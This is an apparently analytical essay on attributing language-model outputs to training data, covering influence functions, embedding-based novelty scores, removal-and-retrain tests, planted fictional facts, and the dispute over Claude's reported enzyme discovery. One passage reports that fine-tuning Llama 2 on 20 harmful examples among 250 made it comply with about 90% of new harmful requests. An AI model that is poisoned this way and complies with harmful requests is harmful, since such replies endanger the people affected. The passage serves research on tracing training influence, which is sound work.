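Ruis and colleagues add that a model is unlikely to learn subtraction and multiplication of small numbers from rare documents. For these calculations, this argument is more persuasive than the replies based on correlations and controls. But arithmetic problems with small numbers are common in training data, so the model could instead have memorised the answers from many copies.

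### Common sums with many copies

The study doesn't discuss this possibility. If 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as the same sum, there are only 231 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 20, and only 210 differences greater than zero. A large corpus could contain each of them thousands of times, so removing one copy would have almost no effect. Ruis and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which language models reasoned better on types of problem that were more common in the training data, as one would expect if the models were recalling parts of the solution.

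Repeating information across many documents makes each one's influence score small, but it doesn't necessarily make those documents rank low. The height of Mount Everest must appear on many web pages, yet pages with the answer took four of the top seven places. For the smaller model, the researchers also found fewer documents containing the steps for reasoning questions than documents containing the answers to factual questions, although a keyword search may miss calculations more often than facts. Repetition alone therefore doesn't fully explain the missing steps.

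The researchers measured influence on the whole worked solution, which makes it more plausible that the model learned the arithmetic from pages that ranked low. A page with 7 − 4 = 3 mainly helps the model predict a single digit. If the model already gives that digit a probability of 99%, the digit carries only 0.01 nats of information, while the choice to begin with "First, let's evaluate the expression" could carry several. Pages with a similar layout would then outrank pages with the right sum, even if the model had learned the sum from the latter. In a short factual reply, the name or date usually carries a larger share of the information.

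The correlations between sums were higher than those between facts. This is evidence against the model having recalled each reply separately, because separate recall should have made the correlations between sums just as low.

But the digits have little effect on the scores, and Ruis and colleagues observe that they hardly seem to affect the correlation either. A model could learn the layout from worked solutions, recall every step from a memorised table of sums, and still produce highly correlated scores. The correlation is evidence that the model learned a shared way of setting out the solution, but it does not show whether the model calculated or recalled each step. Scoring only the digits would test this directly.

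This objection applies less to the slope questions. There are more than 8 million ways to choose two points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100 and a whole-number slope between them. The corpus probably contains at most a small fraction of these questions, so a model that answers most new ones correctly must usually be making a novel inference. It may recall that 62 − 19 = 43, but it still has to combine the steps. This argument relies on the number of possible questions and the model's accuracy, not on attribution. The attribution results add a plausible account of where the model learned the method.

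The shared influence across questions is therefore better evidence of inference than the missing answers, because recall of common sums could also explain their absence. If the model recalled each answer separately, shared influence would be less likely, unless the replies had a similar layout. To measure the effect of layout, researchers could ask for facts in a fixed format of several lines, such as the atomic number, symbol and boiling point of different elements. If influence on those replies also correlated at about 0.9, the pattern would not be evidence of reasoning.

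### Attention layers and fine-tuning data

The study left out the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Ruis and colleagues suggest that these layers may determine the numbers in a reply, which would help explain why the numbers had so little effect on the scores.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* gives some support to this idea. The researchers trained small models on data generated by simple rules, then tested which parts of each model carried over to new tasks. The most useful structure was often in the attention layers, although for some rules it was in the multilayer perceptrons. If Command R is similar, scoring only the perceptrons could explain some of the weakness of the reasoning signal.

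*Procedural Pretraining* tests more directly whether a model can learn a skill from text that doesn't contain the answers. Initial training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding a detail in a long prompt from 10% to 98%. The brackets don't contain those details, so the model must have learned something general from them. But finding a detail in a prompt is a different skill from arithmetic.

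*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies influence functions to fine-tuning, which Ruis and colleagues left out. The training data were worked solutions written by stronger models. Difficult mathematics problems improved both mathematics and coding, while easy coding tasks helped coding most. When the researchers adjusted the training mixture accordingly, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24. This mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so the model answered about three more correctly. Its accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

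This transfer from mathematics to coding contrasts with the lack of correlation between slopes and linear equations in pretraining. One possible reason is that fine-tuning teaches general problem-solving habits. The researchers found that solutions in which the writer explores different approaches helped with both subjects. For mathematics, the most influential tokens tended to be words that connect steps of an argument. This fits the suggestion that much of the measured influence concerns how a solution is written.

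### Social and scientific reasoning in Olmo 3

Command R's training data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the study on it. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They considered the TrackStar scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 categories by topic and format and averaged the scores in each.

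The comparison uses four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning. The other two test knowledge, one of social science and the other of science, technology and mathematics. If reasoning drew on its own kind of text, the two reasoning tests should have similar influence profiles.

Across the 576 categories, the correlation between SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge was only 0.22, whereas ARC-Challenge and the two knowledge tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Subject matter may therefore explain some of the difference that Ruis and colleagues found between reasoning and recall, since their reasoning questions were all mathematical and their factual questions covered general knowledge.

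Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), an article by the institute that built Olmo 3, reports that text rich in dialogue had more influence on both reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests. But the study can't show whether influence on reasoning was weak or diffuse, because TrackStar discards the size of each gradient, and averaging over a category hides whether a few documents had most of the influence.

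Matlin and colleagues also tested whether the influential text mattered through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen documents. For each of 24 topics, they compared unlearning the most influential text with unlearning random text on the same topic. Unlearning the influential text hurt performance on SocialIQA more, by a median of 1.6 percentage points. The difference was close to zero for the two knowledge tests. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential text did slightly less damage than unlearning random text, so the influence scores predicted the effect of removing data for only one of the two reasoning tests.

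## Searches that find no similar text

Researchers can look for a direct source without estimating influence, by searching the training data for text that resembles the answer. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) base a definition of novelty on this approach in *Un-Attributability*, where they count a model's output as novel when the pretraining corpus contains nothing similar to it in meaning.

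### Embedding, retrieval and reranking

The researchers tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public pretraining data. They split each corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens and used the embedding model GIST to turn each chunk into a vector of length one. The chunks and the search index take up about 20 terabytes.

For each output, the researchers compute a vector in the same way and retrieve the 100 chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A slower model, ColBERTv2, then compares the output with those 100 candidates in more detail, because it keeps a vector for every token, whereas GIST condenses a whole chunk into one. For each token of the output, ColBERTv2 finds the closest match in the candidate, then adds up the similarities. The total grows with the length of the text, so the researchers divide it by the number of tokens. They also repeat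 the comparison with pieces ranging from 50 to 500 tokens.

A similarity of 0.72 per token means little by itself. The researchers therefore put human-written text from outside the corpus through the same procedure and calculate

ratio = best score per token for the output / average best score per token for the human text

Suppose a 50-token piece of an answer scores 36 against its best match, or 0.72 per token, and the human text averages 0.80. The ratio is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, so the piece resembles the corpus 10% less than the human text does and counts as novel. An output with several pieces is scored by the median of their ratios. A piece copied word for word would score about 1 per token, which gives a ratio of 1.25. An output with ratios of 0.85, 0.90 and 1.25 would have a median of 0.90 and count as novel, even though one of its three pieces was copied word for word.

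Comparing the scores with those of human text makes them easier to interpret, but it sets a low bar for novelty. A Reddit post that names Paris as the capital of France may be absent from the corpus even though thousands of pages in the corpus state the same fact. The threshold therefore reflects new wording rather than new content. Suppose that answers in which a model recalls a fact in its own words resemble the corpus about as much as human text does. Roughly half of them would then fall below the typical human score. Even if every inferred answer also fell below it, a low score would favour inference by a factor of only 2.

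Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough by looking at where GIST had ranked ColBERTv2's top choices. Most were in the top 20 and few were between 90th and 100th, so a somewhat longer list would probably change little. But the check can't reveal a source that GIST ranks thousands of places down, such as an article about a museum that mentions a painter's birthplace in one sentence.

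### Novelty by task, tuning and size

In the open-ended tests, the human text consisted of 1,210 Reddit and scientific documents. When the models were given the first 1,000 tokens of a document to continue, SmolLM's continuations were about as similar to the corpus as the human text, and SmolLM2's were slightly more similar. Without a document to continue, both model families produced text more similar to the corpus than the human text was. This gap generally narrowed with longer outputs but never closed.

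The researchers also used three sets of tasks. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the models' solutions were about as similar to the corpus as the reference solutions. On OpenRewriteEval, which asks for rewritten passages, similarity was also close to the human level, although it was lower for the SmolLM2 models that had undergone instruction tuning, which is later training on example requests and replies. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, every model except the 1.7-billion-weight SmolLM2 without instruction tuning gave answers that were less similar to the corpus than the reference answers.

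The factual questions produced the most novel answers. If low similarity marked inference, the mathematics problems should have done so, because they require calculation. The choice of baseline probably explains much of this result. A correct solution to a school problem tends to look like the reference solution, so the ratio stays near 1 whether the model calculated the answer or remembered it. A correct reply about a misconception can be worded in many ways, so it may differ more from the reference. The reference answers are also public, and any copies in the corpus would raise the human score and make the models look more novel than they are.

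Instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models were more novel than the untuned ones on all three sets. Davydov and colleagues suggest that tuning encourages more varied explanations. But their index covers only pretraining data, so anything a model learned from the tuning examples can look novel. They acknowledge this for a question about the size of the model's family. The tuned model apologised and said that as an AI it had no personal experiences. They describe this reply as behaviour taught during fine-tuning.

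The SmolLM2 models with 360 million weights produced text less similar to the corpus than those with 1.7 billion, though the pattern was less clear in the older SmolLM family. Larger models may memorise more, as Davydov and colleagues suggest and earlier studies found. However, the two sizes got different questions right. Before tuning, the smaller model had only 40 correct answers on GSM8K and the larger one 394. The smaller model presumably solved the easier problems, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of the questions. Comparing only the problems that both models solved would isolate the effect of size.

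### Why only correct answers

To keep nonsense from counting as novel, the researchers scored only correct answers on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Rewritten passages have no single correct answer, so for those they required a minimum overlap with a reference text.

This filter removes most nonsense, but it doesn't distinguish inference from a lucky guess or a reworded memorized fact. The researchers publish three pairs of answers from the 1.7-billion-weight SmolLM2 model, which show that the score is only loosely related to an answer's origin.

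| Question | Answer before tuning | Ratio | Answer after tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if you swallow gum? | It is not harmful | 4.88 | It can block the digestive system | 0.51 |
| How many people are in your family? | No comment | 4.18 | As an AI, it has no such experience | 0.52 |
| How long does the slower car take? | 60/2 = 30 and 480/30 = 16 hours | 1.31 | 60/2 = 30 and 480/30 = 16 hours | 0.73 |

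The two solutions to the car problem contain the same steps in nearly the same words, but one is rated 31% more similar to the corpus than the reference solution is, and the other 27% less similar. We can't infer from this difference that the tuned model calculated the answer and the untuned model recalled it.

The highest ratios are also hard to interpret. If the score per token is an average of cosines, it can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 4.88 would require the reference answer to score about 0.2 or less. That is surprisingly low for a common statement that gum passes through the digestive system. Both ratios above 4 come from very short answers, so length may still distort the scores even after they are divided by the number of tokens.

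The correctness filter also has problems. It passed "No comment", which takes neither knowledge nor inference, and the warning that gum can cause a blockage, which comes close to contradicting the reference answer. In mathematics, a grader who checks only the final number would also accept a right answer with faulty working.

### Exact word sequences

Older measures of novelty are based on exact matches of n consecutive words. They require no embedding model or judgement about meaning, so anyone can check a match, such as 40 consecutive words of an answer that also appear on a page.

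A missing match is much harder to interpret. A model might copy a 20-word sentence from the corpus but replace the tenth word with a synonym. Five of the sentence's 16 five-word runs include the new word, so 31% of those runs are new. Ten of its 11 ten-word runs include it, so 91% of those are new. The sentence therefore counts as mostly old or mostly new depending on the run length, although its content hasn't changed.

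Davydov and colleagues make this criticism of word sequences and illustrate it with a model output and two passages that convey the same information. As the sequences get longer, the overlap disappears, but the embeddings remain highly similar. They conclude that models draw on their pretraining data over much longer stretches than studies of exact sequences had reported. That conclusion is about similarity in meaning, so it doesn't imply that models copy longer passages word for word.

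Embedding searches can also give a high similarity score to a passage that didn't supply the answer. "The library opened in 1963" and "The library opened in 1936" have almost the same embedding, but only one can be a direct source for the right year. Similarly, a worked slope problem with different numbers could match a model's answer closely even if the model calculated the slope itself. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence of recall until someone reads the matching passage, and an exact search for the date or the numbers is a useful second check.

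### Influential text that does not resemble the answer

The main objection to using similarity for attribution is that a document can influence an answer without resembling it. For example, Ruis and colleagues found that one influential document contained a JavaScript function for slopes, which looks little like a worked solution in English. Davydov and colleagues accept that their test doesn't measure causal influence, and cite earlier work showing that influential examples need not be close to an output in an embedding space.

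This objection refutes any claim that the corpus had no influence on an output with no close match, but it is weaker against the claim that the output has no direct source. The JavaScript function is only indirect evidence, so a model that applied its method to a new problem would still have made a novel inference. A page that states the answer must share at least part of the output's meaning, so a search for similar text could find it.

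But some direct sources share that meaning in a form that an embedding may represent badly. A year can appear in one row of a long table, in a code comment, or in another language. The answer can also take up ten words of a 512-token chunk on a different subject. Tests with planted documents could measure how often the search misses such sources. Without that measurement, a low ratio supports little more than the conclusion that the output is probably not a copy or close paraphrase of a passage in the corpus.

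### The dispute over an enzyme system

Outsiders can run this test only if the corpus is public. With a commercial model, they usually have to search the published literature instead. In September 2026, a dispute over a biological finding was partly about what such a search can establish.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude discovered the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for the enzyme is next to a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA. The repeats are arranged similarly to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers named the enzymes array-associated reverse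 transcriptases, or ARTs, and don't yet know what the system does.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, the agents identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 for closer analysis and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed the tandem repeats, counted them, measured their spacing and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did the laboratory work, which indicated that the array produces a set of short RNAs.

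Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described parts of the system, namely a reverse transcriptase and the non-coding region beside it in MarsHill, a virus with an unusually large genome. The claimed discovery was only that the region contains an array of repeats, and that the enzyme, the array and the partner gene belong together as a family of systems.

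Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said days later that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. Mestre found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA genes more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had not published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it as an assistant. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, which originally ran in The New York Times. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records that seemed to show Claude's extensive involvement in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems.

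Mestre also noted that the agents had used data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that his group had analysed a year earlier. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them.

Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he couldn't demonstrate it. He said that information about his research might have reached the training data, or that the search might have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

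### What a missing publication can show

A literature search tests whether someone had already published the finding. Mestre's concern is that his unpublished drafts entered Claude's training data. Even a perfect search would find nothing, whether that had happened or the agents had worked everything out from the DNA. The lack of a published precedent therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two explanations and favors neither.

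The absence of a publication does count against another explanation, that Claude recalled the whole system from a journal article. This evidence is only as good as the search, and articles may not be the only relevant documents. The Irish Times reports that a company for which Mestre consulted filed for a patent in 2023 on a number of reverse transcriptases, including these. Patent offices normally publish applications after about 18 months, so this one could have become public and entered a training corpus. But the company filed before Mestre's group identified the RNA genes, so the application probably didn't describe the arrays.

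Anthropic's statement about user transcripts is directly relevant to the concern that Claude was trained on Mestre's drafts. The company is in a position to know what it trained Claude on, and Mestre has produced no evidence that his drafts were included. But outsiders can't inspect the training data to verify the statement, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

### A result that came from the database

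Even a complete search of the training data might find no direct source for the ART system, because the agents could have taken the necessary information from the database. The repeats are in the DNA itself, so an agent that reads the sequence next to a reverse transcriptase gene can notice that a pattern of about 200 letters recurs, even if no one has described it. The control questions that Ruis and colleagues used also contain their own answers, so a model can name the tallest mountain on Zog by reading the question.

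If the agents found the pattern this way and no training document describes it, the result is a novel inference. The agents would have learned from the training data how to write search software, read DNA and recognise that the repeats were unusual, but they would have got the facts from the database. Attribution scores cover only the training data, so even perfectly accurate scores would miss the database, the most important source.

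Yoon and colleagues support this account with records of the agents' sessions, in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats. The size of the search also makes the result less surprising, since agents that examine thousands of candidates don't need a tip about which one to choose. Mestre doubts that the agents could have found the systems so quickly without a tip, because the enzymes are rare and their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequence.

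The session records can't fully settle the matter. An agent might examine the right piece of DNA because something in its training made that group of viruses seem promising, and its later analysis would look the same either way. People could also have narrowed the search. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and, according to The Irish Times, didn't describe their precise prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted in a blog post that four of the preprint's six authors were senior molecular biologists. They had the expertise to guide the search, but that doesn't show that they knew about the arrays beforehand.

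The overlap in the experimental data is also ambiguous. If few public experiments record the RNA of these viruses during infection, two groups studying them would probably choose the same one. Mestre acknowledges that coincidences happen in a field where many people do similar work.

No training-data attribution for the result appears to have been published. The preprint's abstract calls Claude's recognition of the repeats "attributable" to signals inside Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, that respond to repeated DNA. "Attributable" here refers to an analysis of the model's internal activity while it reads a sequence. That analysis helps explain how Claude could have spotted the array, but it doesn't show which documents gave Claude that ability or whether any of them described the ART system.

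This case would be easier to investigate than most because the suspected source is a specific set of documents. Mestre could supply his drafts, and an independent auditor could search all of Claude's training data for passages from them. A match would prove that Claude was exposed to the work, though not that the agents used it. If the auditor had access to every stage of training and found neither copies nor paraphrases, leaked drafts would become a very unlikely explanation. The auditor would still need the prompts and full session records to judge how much the scientists guided the agents.

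## Tests in which the source is known to exist

To measure a method's detection rate, researchers need answers whose source they already know. They can delete all the text from which a model could have learned an answer and check that a retrained model no longer gives it, or they can invent facts and train a model on them.

### Removing the source and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences that had the property. If the first model got a test question right and the second got it wrong, they treated the answer as learned from the removed sentences. For each of those questions, they calculated influence scores in the first model and measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among the removed ones. The average of this share over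 the questions is the precision among the top ten.

A model passes one of the grammar questions if it gives "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences about boys or injuries could make the first sentence more probable without teaching the model anything about reflexive pronouns. The researchers therefore ranked each training sentence by

influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

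Both test sentences mention a boy and an injury, so most of the influence they share cancels out.

For the facts, the model had to pick the right answer, such as the capital of Poland, from a list of 5 to 60 candidates. A fact counted as learned only if the model picked correctly under three different wordings. The researchers tested only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences.

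The models used the GPT-2 design and had at most 356 million weights. One group of models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives the results for the largest training sets. The precision figures come from the best of three influence methods. The best method was TrackStar for facts and K-FAC for grammar. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

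| What the model had to know | Right before removal | Lost after removal | Gained after removal | Precision among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 981 of 1,000 | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86 of 100 | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 587 of 1,000 | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 750 of 1,000 | 354 | 103 | 30% |
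| Facts, Common Corpus | 113 of 601 | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 659 of 3,221 | 261 | 158 | 26% |

The scores contain information about the source. The candidates for each fact included a sample of 5 million other sentences, so even 5,000 sentences naming both entities would be only 0.1% of the candidates. A random ranking would almost never put one of them in the top ten.

But precision varied widely between properties, even with the same method and corpus. K-FAC's precision was almost three times as high on "There are few cars" as on "The boy hurt himself". A success rate measured on one type of answer can therefore be very misleading for another. Precision also varied by method. For the word order of questions, it was 15% with TrackStar and 50% with K-FAC.

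Different versions of one method can also produce different rankings. The researchers compressed the query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues had done, for 16 questions per grammatical pattern. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from other versions of K-FAC, although precision was at most 6 percentage points below the best version's.

### Were the removed sentences really the source?

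After the removal, the second model also correctly answered some questions that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains on facts to competition between answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can lead the model to name Prague, rather than Warsaw, as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance is another possible cause, because the two models saw their training sentences in different orders and the researchers trained each model only once.

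If all the gains were due to chance, chance should cause about as many losses. About 30 of the 52 lost facts in Common Corpus, and 158 of the 261 in Wikipedia, might then have little to do with the removed sentences. This is probably an overestimate, because competition between answers must explain some of the gains. But if many of the losses were accidental, the test would partly measure whether the methods can find sources that the first model had not relied on, which could make the methods look worse than they are. The problem is much smaller for "There are few cars" and "I'm not playing anymore", which had only one gain each.

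The researchers' filters also misclassified some sentences. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "There are few cars" caught 78% of the sentences with the pattern. The filter for questions caught 62%, and only 62% of the sentences it flagged had the pattern. The counts of sources in the top ten therefore leave out some real sources and include some sentences that aren't sources. Missed sentences may also be why 912 of the 981 correct answers about "There are few cars" stayed correct after the removal.

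Most of the learned facts also survived, 61 of 113 in Common Corpus and 398 of 659 in Wikipedia. This doesn't show that the model inferred them, because the filter may have missed unusual names for an entity, and a model that knows which cities are famous can often pick a capital from a short list.

One check suggests the scores reflect what the model learned, not just the wording of the question. Precision was higher for questions the model had learned from the removed text than for other questions, under almost every definition of learning the researchers tried. But the gap was small for reflexive pronouns and for word order in questions.

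### What ranked above the facts

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical influential sentence mentioned Paris but not France. Others had the right relation but the wrong entity, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany.

About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that scales every gradient to length one. That step was meant to limit the influence of long documents, but it seems to have favoured short ones. In a very short sentence, one name accounts for most of the gradient, so after scaling it counts for more than the same name in a long sentence.

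A sentence that names only Paris may be correctly ranked. If the model chooses Paris partly because Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals, such sentences did contribute to the answer. To test this, researchers could remove only the sentences that name just one of the two entities, retrain, and see whether the model still gives the answer. The experiment removed many of these sentences together with those that name both entities, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of sentence.

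The grammar sentences counted as misses were often related to the pattern too. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" is indirect evidence for the reflexive pattern in "The boy hurt himself", because it shows a masculine pronoun referring back to a boy, though not a reflexive one. A researcher who read only the top ten might conclude that the model had worked out the pattern from related text, even though the corpus contained many direct examples.

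### Precision is not a detection rate

Two methods with the same precision can differ widely in how often they find a fact's source. Suppose that each method ranks sentences for 100 facts. For 26 facts, the first method's top ten are all source sentences, and for the other 74 it finds none. The second method places two or three source sentences in the top ten for every fact. Both have a precision of about 26%, but their detection rates are 26% and 100%. A failed search with the first method would favour inference over recall by a ratio of at most 1.4, while a failed search with the second would nearly rule out recall.

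Sindlinger and colleagues report precision at several cut-offs, but not the share of facts with at least one source in the top ten. If each place in the top ten had an independent 26% chance of holding a source, that share would be 95%. The true share is probably lower, because a method that finds one source for a fact is likely to find others. Based on the precision figures alone, the share of facts with no source in the top ten could be anywhere from zero to 74% for Wikipedia, and from zero to 65% for Common Corpus.

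Precision can also understate success when there are few sources. If only one page states a painter's birthplace, a perfect ranking puts that page first, but precision over the top ten results is still only 10%. Each fact in the experiment had at least ten sentences, so this can't have lowered the scores, but the experiment also doesn't cover facts from a single page.

The test was easier than a real search in two other ways. It counted any sentence naming both entities as a success, even one that doesn't state the fact, such as an invented sentence about a train from Paris to the south of France. It also included all of a fact's known sentences among the candidates but only about one in 39 of the other sentences in the Wikipedia corpus. A source sentence ranked second in the sample, below one unrelated sentence, would have about 39 unrelated sentences above it in the full corpus and would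 drop out of the top ten.

The researchers also needed an incorrect answer to subtract. When they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer alone, as an investigator usually has to, precision was similar for facts, "There are few cars" and the word order of questions, but much lower for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore".

### Text that states a fact and text that influences it

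Earlier studies of factual recall had found that simple text search was better at locating the source. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know and then tried to trace them. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the text-search method BM25 did better than both a gradient method called TracIn and a search using embeddings. In 2024, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was also better than TrackStar at locating the source in a full pretraining corpus.

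The newer experiment gives mixed support for this advantage. BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexive pronouns, but the task was almost trivial for a word search. The filter had identified the relevant sentences by words such as "himself", and the same word distinguished the correct test sentence from the incorrect one. On facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method because subtracting the incorrect answer left it with little more than one name to search for. It improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

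In their comparison, Chang and colleagues calculated influence on the true answer even when the model would have given a different one. Their largest model answered only 32.4% of a broader set of 1.2 million facts correctly. They limited the number of facts in the test that all their models got wrong, so the share of correct answers there was presumably higher. Still, some of TrackStar's failures must involve facts the model had not learned, so its detection rate for recalled facts may be higher than the measured 51.5%.

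One reply to the poor results is that influence methods were never meant to find text that states a fact. In support of this reply, TrackStar is better than BM25 at finding passages that raise the probability of an answer. According to Chang and colleagues, many of those passages gave the model more exposure to a common name or a type of relation without stating the fact.

This is a reasonable defence of influence scores as measures of influence, but it weakens the argument that a failed search shows the model inferred the answer. If the most influential text often doesn't state the answer even when the corpus does, we should expect many cases of recall to produce a top ten without the answer. An investigator who wants to know whether a direct source exists should start with a text search. Influence scores are more useful for finding out which of the available texts affected the model.

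The gap may narrow in larger models. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and as training continued.

### The case that influence functions fail on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, were more pessimistic about whether influence methods can pick out the relevant training examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight models Llama 2 and Mistral on small datasets. In one test, they mixed 20 examples of harmful requests and replies with varying numbers of harmless ones. They confirmed that the harmful examples mattered as a group. After fine-tuning on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone.

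When half of the data was harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first for more than 92% of Llama 2's harmful replies. When 8% was harmful, they ranked one first for between 0.1% and 7.3% of those replies, which is worse than the 8% expected from picking examples at random. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have ranked first for nearly every reply, a problem that scaling gradients to length one is meant to prevent.

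A simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts succeeded at least 97% of the time on the same model. In another test, the influence methods had to match questions to training examples of the same type. They succeeded 94% to 99% of the time for arithmetic problems but only 27% to 44% of the time for sentences expressing emotions.

The researchers blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also blame the definition of influence, since a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour much. But the matching test assumes that examples of the same type are the most influential, which the researchers did not check by removing individual examples and retraining. The test also favours methods that compare representations, because it defines the right answer by similarity.

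These tests also cover only fine-tuning and older approximations. Sindlinger and colleagues later found useful signals in pretraining with methods that scale the gradients, so the claim that influence functions mostly fail is too broad. Still, the tests show that a method can succeed on arithmetic and fail on other material in the same model, which is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions from a failed search.

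Kowal and colleagues proposed a different kind of remedy in 2026, called Concept Influence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal's group found that ordinary scores tend to pick out examples related to general concepts in a question instead of the specific trait under study. Concept Influence measures influence on a chosen concept in the model instead of on the loss for the answer, by replacing the query gradient in the influence formula with the gradient of a measure of the concept. The method could help researchers trace a general trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. It is less obvious how they would define a concept for one painter's birthplace, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not test the method on facts.

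### Planting invented facts

Researchers can also create a source by training a model on facts that appear nowhere else. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They further trained nine open models, with about 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on these articles and rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and tested whether various methods could find the source of each reply.

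Their measure, Recall@10, is the share of replies for which at least one valid source appears in the top ten. Unlike precision, this is close to a detection rate. They compared eleven forms of text search with two new methods, but didn't test influence functions. One new method adds evidence from the model's internal activity to a text search. The other is a small neural network that learns to match replies with documents by training on replies whose sources the researchers already know.

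| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | Text search with internal activity | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

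The figures for text search are higher than an investigator should expect, because the researchers chose the best of the eleven searches for each model and type of question after seeing the results. An investigator would have to choose one in advance. The choice matters a great deal when answers are short, because a year or a name gives a text search very little to match. With direct questions to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, one embedding search found the source 33% of the time when it used both the question and the reply, but only 4% when it used the reply alone.

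The network must be trained on replies whose sources are known. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier had such replies because they had written the source articles, and they tested the network on articles it had not seen in training. Investigators studying a commercial model would rarely have replies with known sources.

The dataset also contains misleading look-alikes, which the researchers call anti-documents. If an article said that the fictional Lake Orvane dried up in 1874, its anti-document would describe the same lake in almost the same words, but with the year deleted or changed. A method that only detects the topic should rank the two documents about equally, while one that detects support for the answer should rank the original higher.

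Failing to make this distinction can cause errors in both directions. An investigator who reads a top-ranked document about the lake and doesn't find the year may conclude that the model inferred it, even though the original article was just below the cut-off. A program that counts any close match as a source may report one for an answer that the model did infer.

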